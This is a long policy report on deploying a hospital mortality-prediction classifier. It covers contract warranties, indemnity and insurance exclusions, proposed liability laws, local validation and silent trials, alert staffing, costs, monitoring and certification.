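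A warranty of performance has to use a figure that the developer can control. Positive predictive value is a poor choice because it falls when fewer patients die, even if nothing is wrong with the software. Sensitivity is better, but measured sensitivity varies by chance. With 1,000 deaths a year, a classifier with a true sensitivity of 80% will flag about 775 to 825 of those patients in 19 years out of 20, so the developer would breach a promise of "at least 80%" in roughly half of all years. A minimum of 77% would allow for this variation.

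The parties should also measure sensitivity in a silent trial, where staff don't see the alerts. Once alerts are live, those that save patients lower the measured sensitivity, which could put the developer in breach even though the product worked. For live use, the developer could instead warrant that the software receives the inputs it needs, warns staff when it doesn't, and gives the same score whenever it runs on the same data.

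A developer hears about faults from all its customers, while each hospital knows only about its own. Makers of FDA-regulated devices must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, but the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for many tools that produce a single score. Slides from the State of Utah on more autonomous systems list the lack of standard reporting for near misses, bias and adverse events as one of the gaps in regulation.

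A hospital that wants to hear about faults should therefore have the contract require the developer to report them. It might ask for notice within five days of any fault that could suppress alerts, and 30 days' notice of a new model version. It can also ask for an up-to-date copy of the source attributes that federal rules will stop requiring on 28 December. In return, the developer can reasonably ask for notice before the hospital changes a laboratory code or a data feed, because this can break the model.

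The hospital's right to the logs should continue after the licence ends. A family may sue two years after the hospital has switched to another product, when the old developer has little reason to help.

### Why the contract does not bind the patient

A licence binds only the parties that agreed to it. The patient did not, so her family can sue the hospital for the full amount whichever party the licence makes responsible. They can also sue the developer if the law recognises such a claim.

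The English case *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987) shows how a contract between businesses can operate alongside a victim's right to compensation. A company hired out an excavator with a driver, whose negligence killed a man. His widow won her case against the company, and the Court of Appeal let it recover the money from the customer because the hire contract made the customer responsible for the driver. English law does not let a business exclude its liability for a death that its negligence causes, but this clause only moved the cost from one business to another and did not affect the widow's rights.

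Hospitals cannot easily avoid liability for negligence by having patients sign waivers. In *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963), California's highest court refused to enforce a form that required a patient to give up any negligence claim as a condition of admission.

A licence can still affect the patient indirectly. A court may treat it as evidence of what each party agreed to do. If it leaves the cost with a party that cannot pay, the family may never collect the full award.

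### Who pays a $2,000,000 award

Suppose the woman's family sues only the hospital and wins $2,000,000. The licence caps the developer's total liability to the hospital at $250,000, and the hospital's malpractice policy excludes claims involving AI. Assume that the developer can pay, that state law lets one wrongdoer recover from another in proportion to fault, and that a court would assign the developer 40% of the fault. The figures exclude legal costs.

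| Terms of the licence | Developer pays | Hospital pays |
|---|---|---|
| Cap, no indemnity clause, developer's fault not proved | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Cap, no indemnity clause, developer's fault proved | $250,000 | $1,750,000 |
| Cap, indemnity clause subject to it | $250,000 | $1,750,000 |
| Cap, indemnity clause exempt from it | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| No cap, no indemnity clause, developer's fault proved | $800,000 | $1,200,000 |

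An indemnity clause that is subject to the cap can save the hospital from having to prove the developer's fault, but the hospital would recover only $250,000 under it. Under a licence with neither term, the hospital could recover $800,000 by proving its case, so the two terms together may leave it worse off by as much as $550,000. How much it gives up depends largely on whether the cap covers claims for a share of the blame as well as claims under the contract.

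If the indemnity requires the developer to pay only for injuries "caused by" a defect, the two sides may spend years arguing about causation after the family's case is over. A promise to defend any claim that *alleges* a defect applies as soon as the family files a suit alleging one.

An indemnity clause can also require the hospital to cover the developer's losses. If this hospital had agreed to such a clause and the family had won against both, the hospital would have to pay the whole $2,000,000 and the developer's legal fees. Many American states enforce a promise to cover another party's own negligence only if the wording is clear, so the hospital's lawyers should look for that wording before the hospital signs.

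Developers have a fair reason to want a cap. If each hospital has one award like this every 50 years, the average cost to a hospital is $40,000 a year. But a developer with 100 such customers would face an average of two awards a year, which would cost it $4 million without a cap and $500,000 with one. A single bad update could also cause injuries at all 100 hospitals in the same month. A sensible compromise is a separate, higher cap for injury claims, equal to the amount of insurance the developer agrees to carry.

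The insurance exclusion costs this hospital far more than the missing indemnity does. If its policy covered the claim in full, the insurer would pay the family and could then use the hospital's rights under the licence to recover $250,000 from the developer. Because of the exclusion, the hospital pays the other $1,750,000 instead of the insurer.

### What insurers cover and exclude

The hospital's malpractice insurance is the policy most likely to pay for a missed alert. Many such policies do not mention AI. If a policy covers negligence in treating patients and has no relevant exclusion, it should normally cover a careless response to a model's score, just as it covers a careless response to a blood test. But if the policy does not mention AI, the insurer and the hospital could dispute whether choosing a threshold or maintaining a data link is part of treating patients.

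Other kinds of insurance have begun to exclude AI more openly. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The exclusions define generative AI as a model that is trained on data and can create content or responses. An insurer might argue that a mortality score is a "response", though few people would call it generative. A hospital's general liability policy usually leaves out medical treatment anyway, so these exclusions are a bigger threat to developers, who may need general liability insurance for product claims.

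The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for some policies, including those covering directors and professional errors. It applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, which would include a classifier. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Such filings show what insurers may want to exclude later, and do not mean that current customers have lost their cover.

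An exclusion can also affect past events. Malpractice policies in the United States are often "claims-made", which means they cover claims made while the policy is in force. If a patient dies in 2026 and the insurer adds an AI exclusion in 2027, the hospital may have no cover when the family sues in 2028, even though the death was insured when it happened.

Developers often rely on technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers customers' losses when software fails. Many of these policies exclude bodily injury unless the developer pays to add it. A small developer could therefore sign a generous indemnity clause and be unable to pay claims under it. The hospital should ask for the full policy, because a certificate of insurance may not show the exclusions. It should also check its own policy before agreeing to indemnify a developer, since liability insurance often excludes liability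 that the policyholder assumed only by contract.

Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a product through Lloyd's of London that pays for certain losses if an AI tool performs worse than expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. A hospital would need a good local validation to know what performance to expect. This kind of cover would not pay for the 200 deaths a year that the example classifier misses even when it works as promised.

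Malpractice cover for AI itself is newer still. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI said at a *Newsweek* conference that this might be a sign that technology companies are accepting shared liability. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* notes that this cover is a contractual part of the pilot and that the wider law is still unsettled. We can infer little from one pilot of prescription renewals about what insurers would charge for a model that predicts death.

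NHS trusts in England pay yearly contributions to a state-run scheme, which pays clinical negligence claims against them. They still need to check the insurance of any developer whose indemnity they rely on.

### The American Medical Association's proposals

The American Medical Association (AMA) published a liability framework in October 2026, which it describes as a call for "clear accountability", and followed it with a policy in November. Vaidya reports the AMA's argument that physicians should not be expected to stand between AI and patient harm when they have little control over how others develop and deploy the tools. The framework criticizes vendors' indemnity clauses on the same grounds, because a doctor can end up bearing a risk under an agreement she never saw.

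The November policy goes further. According to Bettelheim, the AMA wants federal and state laws that protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

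In the AMA's best example, an AI tool makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results that the doctor has no way to check. Blaming her would probably achieve little. The developer can add a notice about missing results for every hospital at once, and the hospital can monitor the data link. An earlier set of AMA principles, quoted in Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice*, puts liability on whoever is best placed to know the risks and prevent the harm, which in this case is not the doctor.

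However, a new law that protected doctors could leave patients without compensation. In much of the United States, a family suing a developer still has to persuade a court that software is a product or that the developer owed the patient a duty of care. If the law didn't settle those questions, the family might be unable to sue anyone successfully, and the developer's compulsory insurance would not pay out. A hospital's vicarious liability depends on the negligence of its staff, so a law declaring that the doctor was not negligent could also remove the family's claim against the hospital.

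The earlier principles would assign "all applicable liability" to whoever requires a tool's use, which could also backfire. Kaiser Permanente's alert system, which may have prevented hundreds of deaths a year, depended on remote nurses who had to review the alerts. If requiring staff to respond made a hospital liable for every software fault, the hospital might make responding optional, and patients would then lose most of the benefit. It would be better to hold the hospital responsible for what it can control, such as whether the tool suits its patients and whether staff have time to use it.

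Anderson described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and take responsibility for them. Hospitals also worry that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' information. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep using its current approach for generative AI devices and opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. That is a reasonable objection to identical rules for every product, but it is weak for a mortality alert, because failures can be fatal and the developer is often the only party that can compare results across hospitals.

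### Utah's draft

Utah's draft of 24 November 2026 protects doctors more narrowly. It would presume that a clinician who relied on a mistaken AI output met the standard of care, as long as nothing on the screen could reasonably have alerted her to the mistake. A plaintiff could overturn the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the mistake. According to Nonalgorithmic, the presumption would not protect the developer or the hospital, including from claims about how they selected, configured, deployed or monitored the system.

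This works better for the woman with pneumonia than the AMA's proposal does. If the screen showed that her blood test was missing, her doctor would probably lose the presumption. If the screen didn't show that, the doctor would be protected, but her family could still sue the hospital for failing to notice that results were going missing.

The draft is harder to apply to a prognosis than to a diagnosis, because a patient can die even if a predicted 3% risk of death was correct. A court would have to decide whether the error was in the predicted risk, the data behind it or the doctor's decision to rely on it.

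The presumption could also give doctors a reason to prefer uninformative software. If the screen shows more of the software's inputs, a reasonable doctor could detect more errors, so a doctor who misses one is easier to blame. Legislators could reduce this incentive by granting the presumption only when the display shows the main inputs and flags any that are missing. The hospital, which buys the software, also has a reason to choose a more informative product because it remains liable for that choice.

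Different rules would apply to systems that act before a clinician reviews the output. Anyone who controls such a system would count as a health care provider and could face a malpractice claim. This would include the developer and anyone with the practical ability to deploy, configure or disable the system, which may include the hospital. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. This would make compensation more likely, but if the developer had no money, the hospital would have to pay the developer's share.

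Most prognostic classifiers would be "assistive" under the draft, because a clinician decides what to do. An alert that automatically changes a patient's monitoring or orders a test might count as "directive", meaning it carries out a clinical action before anyone reviews it. Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability.

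Hospitals would also have to record, for every AI tool, which version is running, which patients it covers, who may act on its output, who is told about failures and who answers legal claims. These records would help both sides after an injury. A less helpful provision would stop hospitals from requiring anyone to use an AI tool as a condition of employment. If this covered a nurse whose job is to answer alerts, it would create the same problem as the AMA's rule. The state calls the draft "not set in stone" and plans it for the 2027 legislative session.

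### Licensing AI and paying for it

The Cicero Institute, a policy group, would go further than Utah by letting states license companies to provide care through AI. Its *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would require a licensed company to carry the equivalent of malpractice insurance and post a bond, which would give patients a clear defendant with money to pay claims. But Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that if the state did not decide within 90 days, a company would automatically get a provisional two-year license based on its own sworn statement. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions of the act in 2026, but neither passed.

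The discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act, which Senator Bill Cassidy's health committee announced on 29 October 2026, would test Medicare payment for AI that performs a clinical function on its own. A classifier that only advises a doctor would not fit that description. Such payment would still affect liability in practice, because it would give hospitals a financial reason to let software act more independently, perhaps before anyone had settled who pays when it fails. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. A law like that would address the main weakness in the AMA's plan.

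### Compensation without fault

A no-fault scheme compensates injured patients without determining who was to blame. Søren Holm, Catherine Stanton and Benjamin Bartlett argued in 2021 that AI strengthens the case for such schemes, because it can be hard to establish who was at fault when an opaque system makes an error.

New Zealand has one of the broadest no-fault compensation schemes. It covers injuries from treatment, including those caused by a failure to treat in time or by faulty equipment, and in return patients generally cannot sue for compensatory damages. It does not cover harm that results wholly or substantially from the patient's underlying condition. The family of the woman with pneumonia would not have to prove who let the link fail, which is one of the two hardest parts of the case. They would still have to show the other, that she died because of the delay and not simply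 because of her illness.

Dropping the causation requirement as well would be expensive. If a fund paid $100,000 for each of the 200 unflagged deaths in the example hospital, it would need $20 million a year, or $1,000 per admission. Most of the money would go to families whose relatives no alert could have saved. If alerts would have prevented 16% of these deaths, the reduction the Kaiser study estimated for its own patients, that would be 32 deaths. Paying for only those would cost $3.2 million, or $160 per admission, but nobody could tell which deaths they were.

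The United States has used no-fault funds for a few narrow types of medical injury, such as those from vaccines and, in Florida and Virginia, certain severe birth injuries. Officials can define these injuries fairly precisely. A death after a low predicted risk is much harder to include in a list of covered injuries, because many such deaths happen even when the software works properly and the staff make no mistakes.

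Doctors might report mistakes more readily under a no-fault scheme, since an admission would not expose them to a claim for damages. But developers would have less reason to improve their products if they all paid the same levy. The fund could charge more for classifiers with more successful claims, but one hospital would produce too few claims to show whether the classifier was worse or the difference was due to chance. Pooling claims from every hospital that uses a product would give a more reliable answer, if each hospital recorded which version it was running.

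## Getting the classifier approved, installed and monitored in a hospital

After agreeing on a licence, a hospital still has to check whether the classifier works on its own patients and make sure somebody will answer the alerts. The work usually follows these ten steps, though some can overlap.

| Step | Who decides | Document | Common delay | Sign of a token review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name a clinical owner | Medical director | Appointment letter, with paid time and power to pause alerts | No senior clinician is free | The "owner" is a committee |
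| 2. Committee review | AI or patient-safety committee | Minutes stating purpose, patients, threshold and response | Infrequent meetings | The committee has never refused or changed a product |
| 3. Security review and procurement | Privacy, security and purchasing officers | Risk assessment and contract | One reviewer, with no cover for leave | The form omits the legal basis or deletion dates |
| 4. Connection to the record system | Head of IT | Data map and test results for each input | Outside suppliers | Staff tested only made-up patients |
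| 5. Local validation | A statistician outside the project | Report on errors and calibration, by patient group | Slow extraction of old records | The report repeats the vendor's figures |
| 6. Silent trial | The committee | Live results against pass marks set beforehand | Missing live data | The launch date is already fixed |
| 7. Staff training | Ward managers | Log of who has trained | Shift work | Training is an emailed slide deck |
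| 8. Limited launch | Clinical owner and ward managers | Plan with an end date and stopping rules | Too few staff to respond | The "pilot" covers every ward |
| 9. Monitoring | Clinical owner, reporting to the committee | Regular performance report | No analyst | Reports count only how often staff open the tool |
| 10. Withdrawal | The owner can pause alerts; the committee can end them | Dated decision, with the model and logs archived | Staff have come to rely on the tool | Nobody on the night shift can switch it off |

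The first step, naming a doctor or nurse who is responsible for the classifier, is easy to neglect because several groups may already share the job. In the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating it, and about a quarter said four were. Each can then assume that another is checking. Staff can also find a named person more easily when the alerts go wrong.

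The committee can be an existing one. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (September 2025) recommends including people from management, IT, privacy, patient safety and the relevant clinical field, and representatives of staff and patients. The committee should make sure the contract covers the source attributes, and check whether the silent trial needs an ethics board's approval.

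### Waiting for approval

The most detailed evidence on delays comes from the NHS, though it concerns software that reads scans rather than predicts deaths. In 2023 NHS England gave £21 million to 12 regional networks, covering 66 hospital trusts, to install AI for chest scans. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) studied ten of the networks in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, using 51 interviews, 57 observed meetings and other activities, and 166 documents.

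The organisers expected signed contracts by November 2023 and the first use on patients in December. The three networks the team followed most closely signed in March, May and September 2024. By June 2025, a year and a half after the planned start, 43 of the 66 trusts were using the tools.

Losing bidders caused some of the delay by disputing decisions and, in some cases, bringing legal challenges. Many trusts would not or could not process forms that differed from their own templates, so project teams had to repeat the paperwork, and IT staff often had to repeat the technical connection. Dedicated project managers helped, partly because they knew whom to follow up with.

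Every network had to consider equity when choosing a product, but interviewees said this did not generally change the choice, and some called it "box-ticking". A question in any review is probably a formality if nobody can say what answer would lead the committee to reject the product.

*Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes five hospitals in England and Wales that tried to install software for finding spinal fractures on CT scans. Data-protection approval took five to 13 months. The first scan came another seven to 13 months later at four of the hospitals, and the fifth withdrew. The four hospitals took 17 to 20 months from the project's start in April 2022.

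Much of the delay came from waiting for replies. Each hospital had a single data-protection contact, often with no cover for holidays or sickness. Two hospitals took four and six months to answer the first IT request, even though funding was already in place. The amount of paperwork doesn't explain the delays. One hospital required nine forms and took 17 months, while another took 20 months with only one form, which didn't address whether the use of data was lawful or how long the data would be kept.

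The connection can also fail unexpectedly. At one hospital, the system sent the software more than 100 copies of the same scan for each eligible patient, which flooded the workstation with repeat alerts. Engineers worked on the problem for 12 weeks without finding the cause, and the developer eventually wrote a patch to block the duplicates. A classifier that reads laboratory results could instead receive no data, so staff should test every input with real records before anyone sees a score.

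### How many hospitals test their models

American health systems say that immature AI tools are their main barrier to adoption. *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 67 non-profit health systems in autumn 2024, of which 43 responded. Of these, 77% ranked immature tools first or second among six barriers, compared with 47% for financial concerns, 40% for uncertainty about regulation and only 17% for low use by clinicians.

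Two thirds of the health systems surveyed had deployed a tool for early detection of sepsis in at least some areas, and 56% had one for deterioration. But of those working on tools that predict patients' risks, only 38% reported a high degree of success, as judged by one respondent per system, most often a chief medical, health or clinical information officer. While 74% always measured how much staff used their AI tools, only 17% always measured effects on health disparities.

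Local validation is the obvious defence against an immature product, but many hospitals do only part of it. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that about 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, 61% of those hospitals had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. MedTech Dive reports that the figures come from the hospital association's 2023 survey and refer to tests on a hospital's own data.

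Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share that tested all or most of their models rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024 for accuracy, and from 44% to 57% for bias. The survey's 2024 totals are higher, at 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias, because they include hospitals that tested only a few of their models. Nong's figures are close to the stricter count for 2023, so the real improvement is probably about ten percentage points. In 2024, 21% of hospitals did not know whether they had tested for bias.

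### Local validation and the silent trial

To validate the classifier locally, the example hospital could run it on last year's 20,000 admissions, which included 1,000 deaths, and compare the predictions with what happened. The validation report should give sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration for the whole hospital, for each type of ward and for the main patient groups. The hospital needs these results even if the classifier has performed well elsewhere. *From Algorithm to Bedside* warns that a successful test at one outside hospital does not guarantee the same performance at the next.

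A silent trial then checks whether the classifier works on live data, which may differ from the archived data. *The silent trial* describes a model that used images to predict blocked kidneys in infants. Its discrimination was 90% in earlier tests but 50% in the silent trial, no better than chance. The infants' ages, the balance between left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After the team corrected for these differences, discrimination was 85% to 91% in two further sets of live data.

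That was an extreme case. *DEPLOYR* reports a silent trial of 12 models that predicted laboratory results. Discrimination was generally several percentage points lower on live data than on old records, partly because some data in the archive weren't yet available when the models had to make their predictions. A hospital can easily miss this in local validation, because an old record shows all of the day's results but not how late each one arrived.

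*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on how hospitals deploy and oversee AI, notes that silent trials have no formal guidance and that researchers report them in very different ways. The hospital therefore has to decide how long its trial should run, and the number of deaths is a sensible basis for that decision. In three months the example hospital would see about 250 deaths, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within about five percentage points. It would then have to wait 30 days for the last outcomes.

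A hospital with a tenth as many patients would see only 25 deaths in that time, and the margin would be about 16 points, too wide to tell a good classifier from a mediocre one. Small hospitals can partly solve this by pooling results with others that use the same version, but they still have to check their own data links.

### Who answers 2,700 alerts

If checking a flagged patient takes 15 minutes and writing the note takes another five, the example hospital's 2,700 alerts a year will take 900 hours. That is about two and a half hours a day, or roughly half a full-time nurse's working year.

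One half-time nurse could not cover the alerts, though, because they arrive at all hours. Keeping one nurse available around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time posts, and alerts would fill only a tenth of that time. The hospital therefore has to give the alerts to staff who already have other work, or share a team with other hospitals, as Kaiser Permanente did. Alerts from 21 hospitals of this size would keep two nurses busy day and night.

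Raising the alert threshold reduces the work but misses more deaths. The figures below assume that risk scores follow bell curves with the same spread for patients who live and patients who die.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts a year | Staff hours | Deaths missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 90% | 80% | 4,700 | 1,567 | 100 |
| Present | 80% | 90% | 2,700 | 900 | 200 |
| Higher | 68% | 95% | 1,630 | 543 | 320 |
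| Highest | 53% | 98% | 910 | 303 | 470 |

If answering an alert prevents 16% of the deaths that would otherwise follow, the reduction in the Kaiser study, staff would save one life for every four hours of work at the highest threshold. Lowering it to the second-highest threshold would take about ten hours of work for each extra life saved. The next step down, to the present threshold, would take 19 hours per extra life, and the last step, to the lowest, would take 42. Even 42 hours is little work for a life, so a hospital with enough staff might reasonably choose the lowest threshold.

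But a hospital with too few staff could save more lives with a higher threshold. If the example hospital can spare only 600 hours, its staff can answer 1,800 alerts. At the present threshold, they would leave a third of the alerts unanswered. If they answered alerts at random, they would reach about 533 of the patients who would otherwise die. At the higher threshold, they could answer every alert and reach 680. *Optimizing the Implementation of Clinical Predictive Models to Minimize National Costs* notes more generally that the usual measures of a model often leave out the workflow, response rules and staffing limits around it.

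Training has to cover how to respond to a score as well as how to read the screen. Staff should know that about seven in ten flagged patients will live, that an unflagged patient can still die, and whom to call if they disagree with a score. At one NHS site that Ramsay and colleagues studied, a safety review found that staff did not have individual access rights to the imaging system, so the software could not restrict the AI results to trained staff. The site kept a training log instead, but recognised that this would be much harder to manage safely in an emergency department, where staff change more often.

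A limited launch mainly tests whether staff respond to alerts. On wards with a quarter of the hospital's patients, the classifier would produce about 13 alerts a week, which is enough to test this. The launch would not show whether the alerts save lives, because about 50 flagged patients would normally die on those wards in three months, and eight fewer deaths could easily be due to chance.

### What it costs and who pays

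*Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* (Giglio, Macias-Fassio and colleagues, 2026) gives costs for a 450-bed Spanish hospital with about 21,000 admissions a year, close in size to the example hospital. Installation cost €200,000, and maintenance, including monitoring and retraining, cost €100,000 a year. The five-year total is €700,000, or about €7 per admission at the example hospital.

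Their economic model predicts a net benefit of €3.55 million over five years, but this may be too high. The team evaluated its own tool by comparing patients before and after its introduction, so other improvements in care may explain part of the savings. They valued each avoided hospital day at the full average rate, although most of a hospital's costs remain when a bed is empty, and they accept that this gives an upper bound. They also left out the time staff spend answering alerts. At an assumed €40 an hour, 900 hours a year would add €36,000 to annual costs.

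An American estimate is higher. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* assumes a cost of $1 million in the first year and $200,000 a year after that, plus $112,765 a year for staff. The staffing figure looks too low, because the predictive model had a specificity of 51%. If a clinic used it on everyone, it would flag about half of the patients who never needed acute care.

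Hospitals usually pay these costs from their own budgets but do not always keep the savings. An American hospital that receives a fixed sum for a patient's stay gains if the patient leaves sooner. But if the classifier prevents a readmission, the insurer saves money and the hospital may lose income. In the NHS, central funding paid for the chest programme, but local bills can still be unexpectedly high. Vijjhalwar and colleagues had budgeted £6,110 per hospital for a server and its setup, but outside IT suppliers then charged two of the hospitals £20,000 and £15,000.

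Most of these costs don't depend on how many patients a hospital has. By the Spanish figures, a hospital with 2,000 admissions a year instead of 20,000 would pay €70 per admission. It would have only 270 alerts a year, but someone would still have to be available every night to answer them.

In 2024, 86% of American hospitals that belonged to a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. Adoption also varied by record system, with 90% of hospitals that had the market leader's product using predictive AI, compared with 50% of the rest. Small hospitals that adopt a model may be less able to check it. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that Nong and colleagues found local testing was more common in hospitals that had higher profit margins, belonged to systems or built their own models.

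The survey by Poon and colleagues provides little evidence about small hospitals. Only one of its 43 respondents had revenue below $1 billion, compared with about a quarter of American health systems. Just 14% of respondents named a lack of expertise or technology as a leading barrier, but a rural hospital without a data analyst probably would.

### Monitoring a classifier that changes its own results

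Federal rules will soon stop requiring developers of certified record software to manage the risks of their predictive tools after installation. According to Nonalgorithmic, if no one inside the institution monitors them, "no one does". The hospital needs to track several measures, because those that reveal a broken data link differ from those that show whether patients benefit.

| Measure | How often | What it can reveal | How it changes if the alerts save lives |
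|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs and number of alerts | Daily | A broken link or a faulty update | Little or not at all |
| Share of alerts answered, and how fast | Weekly | Overwork or alert fatigue | Little or not at all |
| Death rate among unflagged patients | Monthly | More missed deaths | Not at all, if alerts affect only flagged patients |
| Sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration | Quarterly | A gradual loss of accuracy | Looks worse |
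| The same measures by patient group | Yearly | Unequal errors | Looks worst where the response works best |
| Death rate compared with similar wards without alerts | Yearly | Whether the whole system helps | Improves |

The number of alerts is the easiest of these to monitor, and tracking it can reveal some of the worst faults. The example hospital averages 7.4 alerts a day, so if they arrive independently, a day with none would occur by chance only about once in four and a half years. A day without alerts therefore almost always means that something is broken. A hospital with a tenth as many patients would have no alerts on nearly half of all days, and would need about ten days in a row without one to have equally strong evidence of a fault.

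Accuracy is harder to monitor because successful alerts make the model look worse. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the alerts led to treatment for an additional 16% of patients, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and positive predictive value by about 65%, although the model had not changed.

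The correction is simple if the hospital knows how many deaths the alerts prevented. Suppose they prevent 200 of the 800 deaths that would otherwise occur among flagged patients, as in the earlier example. The records will show 600 deaths after 2,700 alerts and 200 deaths without one. Adding back the prevented deaths gives

PPV = (600 + 200) / 2,700 ≈ 30%

sensitivity = (600 + 200) / (600 + 200 + 200) = 80%,

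which are the classifier's original values. The difficulty is the 200. The hospital has to estimate it from the effect of the treatment and the increase in its use, and if it wrongly put the figure at 100, it would calculate a positive predictive value of 26% and could conclude that the model had deteriorated.

Ansari and colleagues also considered withholding the score from a random selection of patients, which gives accurate figures but becomes hard to justify once the alerts are part of normal care. Another option they considered, adding treatment to the model as an input, can make the problem worse, because doctors treat the sickest patients and the model may learn that treatment is a sign of danger. Their own method has been tried only in simulations. It suits a model that makes one prediction per patient, such as a 30-day score, better than one that issues hourly alerts.

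Given these difficulties, a change in the death rate among unflagged patients is a useful early warning. The rate should stay near 1.2% in the example hospital if the alerts change care only for flagged patients. That assumption failed in the Pennsylvania cancer clinics, where doctors also changed how they dealt with patients the model had not flagged.

The hospital should also record how often a clinician's review changes what happens. In Medicare's pilot of AI for approving treatments in advance, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic. The reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not, which nobody would have known without a record of both decisions.

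### Pausing, withdrawing and reporting

The clinical owner should be able to pause the alerts immediately if scores appear under the wrong patient's name, an important input disappears or the number of alerts changes sharply without explanation. The wards need a fallback, usually the vital-signs score they used before, and should practise switching to it. Staff also need to know when the alerts are off, or they may take the lack of alerts as a sign that patients are well.

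The committee decides whether to withdraw the classifier permanently. Good reasons include more alerts than staff can answer even at a higher threshold, errors in one group that retraining does not correct, or a fair comparison that shows no benefit. A fall in measured accuracy is a reason to investigate before deciding on withdrawal. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire models, so a committee has few examples to follow.

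After an incident, staff should treat the patient, save the inputs, score, model version and logs, and file a report in the hospital's usual safety system. The owner then decides whether to pause the alerts and tells the developer, because other hospitals may have the same fault. If the FDA regulates the software as a device, an American hospital must tell the agency and the manufacturer within ten working days about any death the software may have caused. Near misses, such as a lost result that a nurse noticed in time, are worth reporting too.

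The Joint Commission and CHAI also recommend that hospitals report confidentially to an independent body, such as a patient safety organisation, that can look for patterns across hospitals. ECRI, a non-profit safety group, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026). Voluntary reporting may encourage frankness, but nobody can calculate an error rate from it, because hospitals that report more errors may simply be more careful.

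### Certification by the Joint Commission

In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI that covers seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, monitoring, incident reporting, assessment of risk and bias, and training. The guidance advises hospitals to check a tool more often the more directly it informs decisions about patients. It also suggests asking vendors whether they will test or adjust a tool using data from a sample of local patients.

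In June 2026 the Joint Commission introduced a voluntary certification that covers largely the same topics. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that any health care organisation can apply and that the programme does not certify individual products. A certified hospital could therefore still use an inaccurate classifier. Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, reports that the Joint Commission's leaders designed the programme for small rural clinics as well as large systems. However, certification does not provide the staff that a small hospital lacks, such as an analyst or a night nurse.

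Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate. The reviewers looked at its oversight, privacy safeguards, handling of bias, monitoring, staff training and information for patients. The announcement gives no figures on whether patients did better. The American College of Radiology plans a similar accreditation for radiology departments, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

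It is too early to know whether certified hospitals have fewer deaths or errors. Some of the individual checks have better evidence, because silent trials have found serious faults before they could affect care. A useful study of certification would compare missed deaths, answered alerts and incidents across hospitals certified at different times. Comparing certified hospitals with uncertified ones would be misleading, because well-funded hospitals are more likely to apply.

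### Are the checks worth the delay?

Developers and some doctors complain that these steps keep useful tools from patients, and under some assumptions the numbers support them. If answering alerts prevents 16% of the deaths among the 800 flagged patients who would otherwise die, about 11 more patients die for every month the example hospital waits. A delay of 18 months would mean 192 more deaths, and even a three-month silent trial would mean 32.

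These figures assume that the classifier works from the first day and that the response is as good as Kaiser's, which is doubtful because randomised trials have had mixed results. If the classifier's performance fell to chance, as the kidney model's did in its silent trial, and it still flagged 2,700 patients, it would flag only 135 of the 1,000 patients who die. Staff would spend the same 900 hours, and would have good reason to ignore the alerts even after somebody fixed the model. Hundreds of American hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model before the Michigan team published evidence that it performed poorly.

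The complaint is most justified when it is about delays. In the NHS fracture project, unanswered requests and staff leave without cover delayed hospitals by months without making the software safer. Hospitals could accept one another's security reviews, let IT staff begin before the privacy form is complete, and appoint a second person who can sign. They should keep local validation and the silent trial, but set the trial's length in advance and launch promptly if the classifier passes.
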